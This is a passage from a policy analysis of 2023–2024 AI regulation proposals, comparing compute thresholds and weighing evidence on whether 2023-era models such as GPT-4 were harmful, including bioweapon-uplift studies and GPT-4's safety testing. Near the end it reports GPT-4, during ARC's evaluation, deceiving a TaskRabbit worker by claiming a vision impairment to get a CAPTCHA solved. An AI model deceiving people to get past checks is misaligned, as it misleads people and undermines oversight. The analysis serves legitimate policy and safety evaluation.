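| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
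| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | About 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

Falcon 180B is an open-weight model from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. None of these models reaches 10^26 FLOP, and only the smallest Llama 2 is below 10^23. Proposals from 2023 used both figures as thresholds, although the higher is 1,000 times the lower.

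GPT-4 would have passed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 only if the estimate of its training compute were almost five times too low. It would have stayed under the EU's threshold of 10^25 if the estimate were a little more than twice too high. It is therefore more certain that GPT-4 fell below SB 1047's threshold than that it exceeded the EU's.

Some proposals also used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 percent. In their own developers' tests, Claude 2 scored in the high seventies and GPT-4 scored about 86 percent.

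### The proposals compared

Two advocacy groups with similar names proposed the lowest thresholds. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning nonprofit, suggested rules in a 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn quoted the comment's thresholds in a January 2024 essay about safety groups and open-weight models.

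In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) announced that the Center, a new lobbying organisation in Washington, had drafted legislation for a federal authority that would license advanced AI and monitor the hardware used to train it. The authority would also have had emergency powers to shut down frontier development.

| Proposal | Date | Threshold | Duty | 2023-era models covered |
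|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | Stop training for at least six months | None |
| Center for AI Safety comment | 2023 | Any of 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Requirements that, according to 1a3orn, open-weight developers could not meet | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 13B and 70B |
| Center for AI Policy, first version | August 2023 | Any of several, including 1 trillion training tokens or 70% on MMLU | Licence | GPT-4, Claude 2, every Llama 2 |
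| Center for AI Policy, revised | 2023 | As before, without the token count | Licence, with existing open models exempt | GPT-4, Claude 2 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example | Licence | GPT-4, probably Claude 2 |
| Biden order | October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Report to the government | None |
| SB 1047 as introduced | February 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Certify that the model is safe, or adopt safeguards | Probably none |
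| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents | GPT-4; Claude 2 uncertain |
| SB 1047, final text | August 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Test, publish a safety plan, undergo audits | None |

### Proposals that reached existing models

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is the clearest case. Senator Blumenthal's office gave no numerical threshold, but wrote that companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" should have to register with the oversight body, as should companies whose models serve high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. GPT-4 had been on the market for six months, so the senators meant to cover existing systems as well as future ones. It is less clear which weaker models would have been covered. Claude 2 competed directly with GPT-4 and would probably have needed a licence. Llama 2 was weaker, and its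 status would have depended on how a bill based on the framework defined "sophisticated".

Under the Center for AI Safety's comment, a model needed to meet only one of the three tests. Llama 2 70B fell just short of two of them, with 70 billion parameters and a score of 68.9 percent, but Meta had trained it with more than eight times the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The comment described that threshold as roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. By the formula, GPT-3 took about three times that much, so the rule would have covered it too, though it dates from 2020. The rule would also have covered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which hobbyists run at home.

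Other respondents to the NTIA's request wanted a much narrower scope. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* asked the agency to reserve the strictest measures, such as licensing and external audits, for the most powerful systems, "especially ones that are yet to be developed". The idea of regulating only successor models therefore already existed in 2023, but the Center for AI Safety proposed a different scope.

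#### The Center for AI Policy's first draft

The Center for AI Policy left the fullest record because its staff defended their thresholds in public. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, the Center for AI Policy (2023) said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Readers who looked up the definition of frontier AI disagreed. One pointed out that developers had trained nearly every language model of the previous six months on a trillion tokens or more, and listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. Another searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 3,276 results, all of which, as that reader understood the proposal, would have had to go through government review.

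The staff answered, "It's probable that none of the current models are capable of catastrophe." They had deliberately set the test score just above Llama 2's. They reasoned that requiring a licence for anything weaker would achieve little, since people could download Llama 2 instead, but that somebody might build a better open model into something dangerous. They also wanted the authority to have legal power over every model that could be dangerous. They accepted that this would cover some harmless models, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.

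They revised the draft by dropping the token count, promising to exempt open models that were already released, and describing a fast-track exemption for clearly safe models. They also planned to move to tiers, with only a reporting duty for the lower ones. They rewrote the assurance to say that the rules would affect a few leading companies "and people working with their models".

With these changes, the rules would not have covered Llama 2, but they would still have covered people who were improving it. According to one reader, dozens of retrained versions already scored above 70 percent. The promised exemption would have protected those versions, but someone who produced a similar one a month after the law took effect would have needed a licence or a place on the fast track.

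By 2025 the Center for AI Policy had raised its threshold substantially. Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, ten times the figure in SB 1047.

### 1a3orn's case against the safety groups

In the January 2024 essay, 1a3orn argued that many organisations had backed rules that would have made it illegal to release the weights of existing models, and that even more had backed rules that would have held open models at about the level they had already reached. When users of open-weight models complained that safety groups wanted to ban the models they relied on, they were often told that the groups only wanted to restrict a handful of future ones. 1a3orn wrote the essay to show that this reply was false.

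The essay's claims about scope are largely accurate. The compute arithmetic confirms what it says about the Center for AI Safety. The essay is also right that the Center for AI Policy's first draft would have put Llama 2 under a new agency, although it omits the later promise to exempt existing open models. The Center for AI Policy's staff wrote in replies that they wanted to avoid "pushing the frontier of open source AI", which supports the essay's charge about holding open models at their current level.

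1a3orn also reports a later interview in which the Center for AI Policy described a "high risk" category of models that nobody could release openly. The category would have started at 3 × 10^24 FLOP or a score of 85 percent on MMLU. Falcon 180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeded the compute threshold. No open model had reached the MMLU score, but GPT-4 had, so the rule would have kept open models permanently below GPT-4.

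Another example in the essay comes from The Future Society, a think tank that proposed special duties for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, or scoring between 68 and 88 percent on MMLU. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 met both criteria. Under the proposal, providers would have needed a way to withdraw a model after release. OpenAI could do that by switching off its service, but Meta could not recall Llama 2, so the duty would have effectively banned Meta from releasing the model openly.

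The essay also quotes campaigners. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called for government action to stop the release of Llama 2. According to 1a3orn, Ladish thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. The campaign group PauseAI wanted to require government approval for training models above a certain size, and suggested a threshold of one billion parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, was above that threshold.

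The essay uses the word "ban" more loosely, applying it to licences, withdrawal duties and changes in liability law as well as to actual prohibitions. A licensing authority, however, might have approved Llama 2. The essay also says the Center for AI Safety's requirements would "effectively ban" open release, but doesn't explain what they were. The charge applies only to open weights. A company that kept its model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could have met most of these duties and continued to sell it.

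The essay's examples were a consultation comment, a lobbying group's draft, a policy paper, interviews and social media posts. None came from a bill before a legislature. They disprove the claim that nobody wanted to restrict existing models, but they don't show that lawmakers came close to doing so. The texts that governments and legislatures did adopt mostly used different cutoffs for which models they covered.

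### The reply that the rules were meant for successors

Defenders of frontier regulation answer that they were trying to regulate the next models, so GPT-4's harmlessness is irrelevant. Readers can check this claim about scope against what the defenders wrote at the time.

The argument fits the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues based their definition on dangerous capabilities that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might have them. In an appendix on putting this into law, they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold and proposed exempting every model below it, to give small companies and academics certainty. They estimated that training a model of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone. The threshold was almost five times GPT-4's training compute, so GPT-4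 would have been exempt.

The appendix contains one exception, because someone could take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with at least 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP, one or two orders of magnitude below the main threshold. Llama 2 70B falls just short of the lower figure. The requirements would have covered Falcon 180B if regulators had chosen 10^24, and Llama 3.1 405B in either case.

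The white paper also proposed that if an assessment found no severe risk, the developer would face no further restrictions on release under the frontier rules. If the assessment found no severe risk but left serious doubt, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, after which regulators could classify it as safe. Under such a scheme, the developer of a harmless frontier model would have had to have it assessed and perhaps monitor it for a year.

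As worded, the pause letter would not have covered GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, because it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. It would have affected projects under way in mid-2023, such as Google's training of Gemini, which was meant to compete with GPT-4.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Biden order used two definitions. The first described a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful in many contexts and good at tasks that pose serious risks. The second was a numerical threshold that determined who had to report until the Commerce Department replaced it. This was 10^26 FLOP for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were not trained mainly on biological sequences, so the lower threshold did not apply to them, and no 2023-era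 chatbot triggered the duty to report. The companies did have to report on larger models they were planning.

SB 1047 would have covered no model that was publicly available in the summer of 2024. Ball, who opposed the bill, conceded this in Hyperdimensional that summer, and he had no reason to make the bill look narrower than it was. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models at the time, used 38 percent of the bill's threshold for training compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis from June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the bill's subject as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

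The bill also did not cover people who retrained existing models. Under the committee's proposed amendments, a retrained model became a new covered model only if the original was covered and the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than Epoch AI estimates for the whole training of GPT-4.

#### How much distance the threshold gave

SB 1047 would have applied to no model when the legislature passed it, but to several within about a year if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate Anderljung and Korinek cited. At that rate, training compute would grow from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the bill's threshold of 10^26 in about 13 months, and from Llama 3.1 405B's level in about eight.

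Critics of the bill could therefore accept the reply about successors and still object. On a podcast that SecurityWeek quoted before the veto, the investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends such thresholds, acknowledges that a model's size does not always indicate how dangerous it is. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to cover too many models.

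The reply therefore shows that a rule would have left out the models of 2023, but not whether the models it did cover would turn out to be dangerous.

### Two clauses that SB 1047 lost

The early drafts of SB 1047 had two clauses that dealt with this problem. One extended the bill to cheaper models that performed as well as the large ones, and the other exempted models that were demonstrably safe. The legislature removed both in June 2024.

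#### Models of comparable performance

The bill as Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly on the usual benchmarks, including those that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general ability. The words "in 2024" caused confusion because they could mean that the compute threshold applied only to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April that the words were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

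The California Legislature's text of 8 April made the comparison more exact. It covered a model if the developer used enough compute to expect the model to match or beat one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The date now served to fix the level of ability at whatever 10^26 operations could produce that year. A fixed compute threshold would have exempted stronger models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

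The bill probably would not have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with older methods and about a fifth of that compute. But the February wording left room for doubt. No public model had passed 10^26 operations, so nobody could measure what "similar" performance would be. Tests such as MMLU also have a maximum score, so a model that scores 86 percent can never be more than 14 points behind a better one, and a cautious lawyer might have called that similar. Even on this reading, the bill would have had little effect on GPT-4 itself, because many of the duties applied before training began. It would have affected companies that wanted to build a new model as good as GPT-4.

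The clause would have mattered more as time passed. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the Center for AI Policy's draft worked through a similar case, in which methods become twice as efficient every year, so that after ten years a developer can do with 10^24 operations what once took 10^27. Whatever the threshold, a rule based on capability will eventually cover small companies and universities, and a rule based on compute will eventually miss models as strong as the ones it was written for.

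#### The exemption for models without hazardous capabilities

The other clause was meant to keep harmless models out. Under the February text, a developer had to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. A hazardous capability was one that made a critical harm significantly easier to cause.

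The bill offered a shortcut. The developer could make the determination if its model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than either of these:

- a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities";
- another model that already had a positive safety determination.

Once one company had shown that its model was safe, developers of weaker models could rely on that result. A developer that certified that its model qualified was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Amendments in March protected developers who made honest mistakes, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

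In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered a version of this idea, in which the rules would apply only to models more capable than the most capable one known to be safe. The rules would then cover fewer models as evidence came in. But they noted that a new model may look weaker than a safe one by most measures and still be more dangerous in some respect, because its developer used different data or a better algorithm.

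The California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" on 16 April and made it optional. Its 5 June text softened the standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, and let a model qualify if it was only as capable as a safe one, where previously it had to be less capable. The same text removed the comparable-performance clause and added the $100 million condition. About two weeks later, the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption as well, as part of amendments that it said would clarify and strengthen the bill.

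Some of the bill's supporters regretted the removal of the exemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, wrote that it had been an excellent protection against covering harmless models, because a developer whose model was behind the safe frontier only had to point this out. He complained that opponents had misrepresented it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that removing it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

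The exemption would have helped followers more than leaders, however. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger safe model to point to, so it would have had to adopt the full set of safeguards before training and could have claimed the exemption only after its own tests. Even if the model proved harmless, the company would have spent months under the bill's main duties, while companies behind it would have spent almost no time under them.

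#### What the changes did to the bill's scope

Deleting the comparable-performance clause narrowed the bill by excluding models that were cheap to train, however capable they became. Deleting the exemption broadened it, since every model above the threshold then had to meet the duties, even one plainly weaker than a rival known to be harmless.

The $100 million condition would have narrowed the bill further as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might already cost only $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. From 2027 a state body could have changed the compute threshold, but the committee pointed out that only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. Officials therefore could not have extended the bill to models like Llama 2, whose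 training cost a small fraction of that amount.

### The European threshold

The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. GPT-4 was trained with twice the threshold amount of compute, and Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times. Llama 2 70B was trained with one-twelfth of the threshold amount, so its developer would have had only the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models.

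The reply about successor models doesn't work for the EU as it does for California, because EU legislators chose a threshold that a well-known model had passed more than a year earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the European rules still cover more models and more kinds of risk than any US state law.

A developer can, however, try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, which gives harmless models a way out much like the one California removed. The duties also began only in August 2025, and developers got two more years for models already on the market. GPT-4 was well over two years old when the duties began, so the Act did not burden it while people were finding out whether it was safe.

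### Where the reply succeeds

The successor reply holds for the final version of SB 1047, the Biden order's reporting rule, the pause letter and the white paper's suggested threshold. It probably holds for the first draft of SB 1047 too, though the clause on similar performance was vague enough to leave companies with models like GPT-4 in some doubt. It fails for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the Center for AI Safety's comment and the Center for AI Policy's 2023 draft. Under the EU AI Act, it holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-4.

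Opponents most often direct the argument at SB 1047, where its first premise is false. The argument applies better to the licensing proposals of 2023. Two of them covered GPT-4, which their supporters either named as the example or admitted was probably not capable of catastrophe. Defenders who say that nobody wanted to regulate the models of 2023 are wrong about those proposals. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, a sponsor of SB 1047, was among those who made them. Even though the bill's limits were in the text, it was not unreasonable for a legislator in 2024 to distrust them because of what its sponsors had asked for a year earlier.

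To use the argument against SB 1047, an opponent has to change the premise and claim that the models the bill would have covered, those above 10^26 FLOP, were also harmless. Most of these models appeared from 2025 onwards. GPT-4's record is only indirect evidence about them, and its strength depends on the evidence that GPT-4 was harmless and on how closely its successors resembled it.

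## How harmless were the models of 2023, and how is that known?

No investigator has publicly traced a critical harm, as SB 1047 defined it, to GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 or any other model of 2023. The argument's second premise, that these models caused no catastrophic harm, is therefore true as far as anyone knows. The stronger claim that they were harmless is false. It is hard to say why there was no catastrophe, since the models may have been unable to help with one, or their developers may have stopped them from helping.

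### What the records contain

The most detailed record of GPT-4's first year is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), for which researchers at Google collected 191 cases of deliberate misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a tool that gathers material from millions of websites and social media accounts, and also searched by hand.

Little in the collection resembles a critical harm. Cyberattacks account for 1.2 percent of the recorded tactics, and terrorism and extremism for 1.6 percent. The extremists used AI to run fake accounts and mass-produce content, and none used it to build a weapon. In one expensive case, a finance worker transferred $25 million to criminals who had used AI to impersonate several colleagues on a video call. That is a twentieth of SB 1047's $500 million threshold. Even a larger loss would not have counted,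 because the criminals neither attacked critical infrastructure nor left a model to act largely on its own.

Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI by March 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, covers evidence published through November 2025. It describes criminals and state-linked hackers using AI, but treats biological weapons as a danger that developers could not rule out in tests of later models.

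SB 1047 also covered harm from a model that commits what would be a serious crime with little human oversight. For this kind of harm, the models' limitations are better evidence than any list of incidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the AI agents of early 2025 could reliably complete only programming tasks that take a person less than ten minutes, and as of late that year nobody had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. GPT-4 was older and weaker, so it almost certainly could not have carried out such an attack in 2023.

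### What the records could have missed

An event that kills many people or causes $500 million of damage is easy to notice but much harder to connect to a model. Investigators would have to recover the attacker's conversations with the model, or the developer would have to recognise them in its logs.

Incident databases mostly contain cases that a journalist or a victim has already linked to AI. Victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations may never reach the press, so the databases are a poor guide to how common fraud is. They are more reliable for mass casualties, which reporters would cover whatever the cause, though the first reports might not mention AI.

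Developers can look at misuse more directly. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises their findings, which include state-linked groups using hosted models to study known software flaws and write code for hacking tools. But a company can see what its customers ask for, usually not what they do with the answers, and it decides how much to publish. Meta also has no logs of what people do with Llama 2 on their own computers.

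A serious case could most easily have gone unnoticed among cyberattacks. One industry source counted 87 percent more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the previous year. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI's part in the growth of data theft as limited and probably secondary, but says that causal effects are difficult to establish. If a 2023-era model had decisively helped one gang carry out a very costly attack, the public might know about the attack but not that a model was involved.

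Biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cite a terrorism database that lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. If the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1 percent a year before GPT-4 and chatbots doubled it, the probability of three years without one would be 94 percent, compared with 97 percent if chatbots had made no difference. Three such years therefore barely help to distinguish between those two assumptions. They do count against more alarming ones, because if chatbots had raised the chance of an attack to 50 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would have been one in eight.

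### Harm below the threshold

Much smaller harms did occur. Marchal and colleagues found that people most often misused AI to sway public opinion (27 percent of reported cases), to make money from products and services (21 percent) and to commit scams and fraud (18 percent). Someone imitated President Biden's voice in automated phone calls, apparently to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. Bullies made fake nude images of high school students. Most of this misuse took little technical skill.

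The number of victims is uncertain but not trivial. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The attempts to sway opinion seem to have had less effect. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the material widely.

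Some people have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions these deaths and notes that investigations are continuing. Some of the cases may involve models released after 2023, and it is rarely possible to tell how much a conversation contributed to a suicide. Still, these deaths are reason enough to qualify any claim that chatbots are harmless.

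Only part of this record involves frontier language models. Marchal and colleagues recorded whether each tactic used text, images, audio or video, and text accounted for 78 of 258 entries. For impersonation, the most common tactic, text accounted for 3 of 56. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 produced text, so most of the impersonation and nearly all the sexual imagery came from other kinds of generator. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered those generators. The harms of text models included fake news articles, imitations of other people's books, and networks of invented social media users.

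Opponents of SB 1047 can accept all of this, because the bill was never meant to prevent it. The claim that the models of 2023 caused no known catastrophe is defensible, but one victim is enough to refute the claim that they did no harm. The difference matters for the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, which did cover some of these lesser harms.

### Two experiments on biological attacks

Researchers can test whether a model would help with an attack before one happens. Two teams measured how much chatbots helped people plan or research biological attacks, and published their results in January 2024, shortly before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. Their results apply only to the systems of 2023, because the models they used are now long out of date.

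Mouton and colleagues carried out their study at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. They asked 12 teams of three researchers to each plan an attack on behalf of a fictional group, such as a doomsday cult. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three, chosen at random, had only internet access, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the study does not name. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored how workable the plans were, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless).

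The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested individuals on shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They had up to five hours to answer written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

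| Comparison with internet access alone | Difference in average score | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: accuracy, experts | +0.88 out of 10 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI: accuracy, students | +0.25 out of 10 | Not significant |
| OpenAI: completeness, experts | +0.82 out of 10 | Not significant |
| OpenAI: completeness, students | +0.41 out of 10 | Not significant |
| Mouton and colleagues: both chatbots | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | p = 0.64 |
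| Mouton and colleagues: chatbot A | +0.12 | p = 0.87 |
| Mouton and colleagues: chatbot B | −0.56 | p = 0.25 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Neither team found a statistically significant effect, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

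#### What an insignificant result can rule out

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so an insignificant result does not mean that there was none. It is more useful to ask which effects the data exclude. For the RAND study, the published figures are enough for a rough answer. The difference of 0.22 and its test statistic of 0.49 imply a standard error, a measure of random variation, of about 0.45. With 12 teams, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.23 standard errors in each direction:

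−0.22 ± (2.23 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

So the data are compatible with chatbots making the plans more than a point worse or almost a point better. Teams without a chatbot averaged 3.52, and the scorers considered a plan satisfactory only if it scored at least 7. Even at the top of the interval, the average plan made with a chatbot would have scored about 4.3, which the scorers would still have called problematic. The study is therefore good evidence that these chatbots did not turn poor plans into workable ones for teams like these, though it can't exclude a modest improvement. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as 0.22.

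Results also depended heavily on who was in a team. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two knew little about biology or chatbots and, despite having a chatbot, produced two of the three worst plans in the study. The third, whose members were highly experienced with chatbots, produced the best plan, which scored 5.24. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered other scores. The team's high score came mainly from its careful reading of the scientific literature.

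The averages in the OpenAI study point the other way, and its statistics were disputed. When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance cutoff by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a p-value would have to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

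Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it protects against researchers who search for any pattern they can find, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that the chance of getting five heads in five coin tosses is 1 in 32. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI had chosen as a level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

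Marcus is right about the main comparison. But the coin comparison ignores the fact that the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain slightly better biologists could have come out ahead every time. The four-to-one result is weak too. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that score anyway, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 probably helped experts find and organise information, but the study was too small to measure well how much it helped, and can't support the claim that it gave no uplift.

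OpenAI also pointed out that scientists usually set a high standard of proof to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but that in a safety test, overlooking a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm.

#### From a plan to a weapon

Neither study asked participants to make anything. One tested planning and the other tested access to information, so Walsh thought both teams had overstated their conclusions. He also noticed that the OpenAI scoring could understate what participants knew. A participant who missed an early step received no credit for later ones, so they might score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

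OpenAI's researchers found that dangerous instructions were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare, which suggested to them that laboratory access and practical skill are the main obstacles. If so, a chatbot that only improves access to information adds little danger. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes how much the need for practical skill protects anyone. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and warns that safety assessments which rely on the need for hands-on knowledge may create false confidence. Making explosives differs from growing a pathogen, so the case is suggestive at most, but it does show that a determined attacker may acquire skills that an assessor expects him to lack.

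### Incapable or safeguarded

The models of 2023 could have a clean record either because they were unable to give serious help with an attack or because their developers trained them to refuse and watched for misuse. An incapable model is safe whatever its developer does, while a capable one is safe only as long as those safeguards work. If the models were incapable, safety rules could not have prevented a catastrophe by them. If safeguards made the difference, the clean record is partly the result of the kind of work that SB 1047 would have made compulsory, and citing the record as proof that such work was unnecessary is misleading.

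The two groups in the OpenAI study used different versions of GPT-4. The students had the ordinary version, which refused some requests, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around the refusals. The experts had a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Their gain is therefore a better measure of what GPT-4 could do, and it was still less than one point out of 10. The experts gained more than the students, but this doesn't prove that the refusals worked, since experts may be better at asking questions and judging the answers.

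In the RAND study, chatbot A refused many detailed questions and chatbot B discussed an attack more readily, but the teams with chatbot B scored lower on average. Mouton and colleagues read the conversations and found disturbing answers, none of which seemed to go beyond what was already on the internet. California's SB 1047 would probably have excluded help of that kind, because it made an exception for publicly accessible information. The team that was good at getting around safeguards did not need that skill for the central parts of its plan. These observations suggest that for biological planning the models were limited more by their knowledge than by their refusals. However, Mouton and colleagues tested no model without safeguards, which is the main gap in this evidence.

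Open-weight models provide a cleaner test on a much larger scale. Since July 2023, anyone has been able to download Llama 2 and remove its safeguards, yet no one has traced a catastrophe to it. Because users could remove the safeguards, the most likely explanations are that the model offered too little help in causing a catastrophe or that very few people wanted such help. The public record of catastrophes does not support Jeffrey Ladish's reported warning about billion-dollar damage from Llama 2, although nobody has measured the many small harms that might add up to a large sum.

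Llama 2 was considerably weaker than GPT-4, however, so its record doesn't show what harm GPT-4 would have done without safeguards. Marcus wrote in his critique that nobody knew whether open models without safeguards would be more useful to attackers than the commercial ones. Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence, because its weights are also public and it took almost twice GPT-4's estimated training compute. No one has traced a catastrophe to it either. That evidence is limited, because few people own the hardware to run a model of that size, and anyone who wanted to misuse AI soon had stronger models to choose from. But the model has been available for more than two years, and its record makes it less likely that only OpenAI's safeguards kept GPT-4 from causing a disaster.

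## Could anyone have known in 2023 that the models were safe?

Much of the evidence that GPT-4 was harmless came after the first proposals. The pause letter, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Biden order all came before the two experiments on biological attacks, and the three years without a catastrophe had not yet passed. Defenders of early regulation therefore object that critics are judging a decision by how things turned out, when lawmakers could use only what people knew at the time.

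The objection is sound for the models that came after GPT-4, because nobody could test them before they existed. It is weaker for GPT-4, because testers had already looked for most of the dangers that SB 1047 later named, and their findings were incomplete but fairly reassuring.

### What testers knew about GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. It recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and computer security to look for dangerous behaviour. The experts had access to an early version with few safeguards, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report on the model, describes what they found.

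Weapons specialists asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate, and OpenAI thought this would help people without scientific training most. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that could have delayed an attacker, and longer answers were more often wrong. The specialists could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment.

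The computer security experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given facts about the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. It could not, but one exercise produced an alarming detail. The model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

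### What they had not tested

ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

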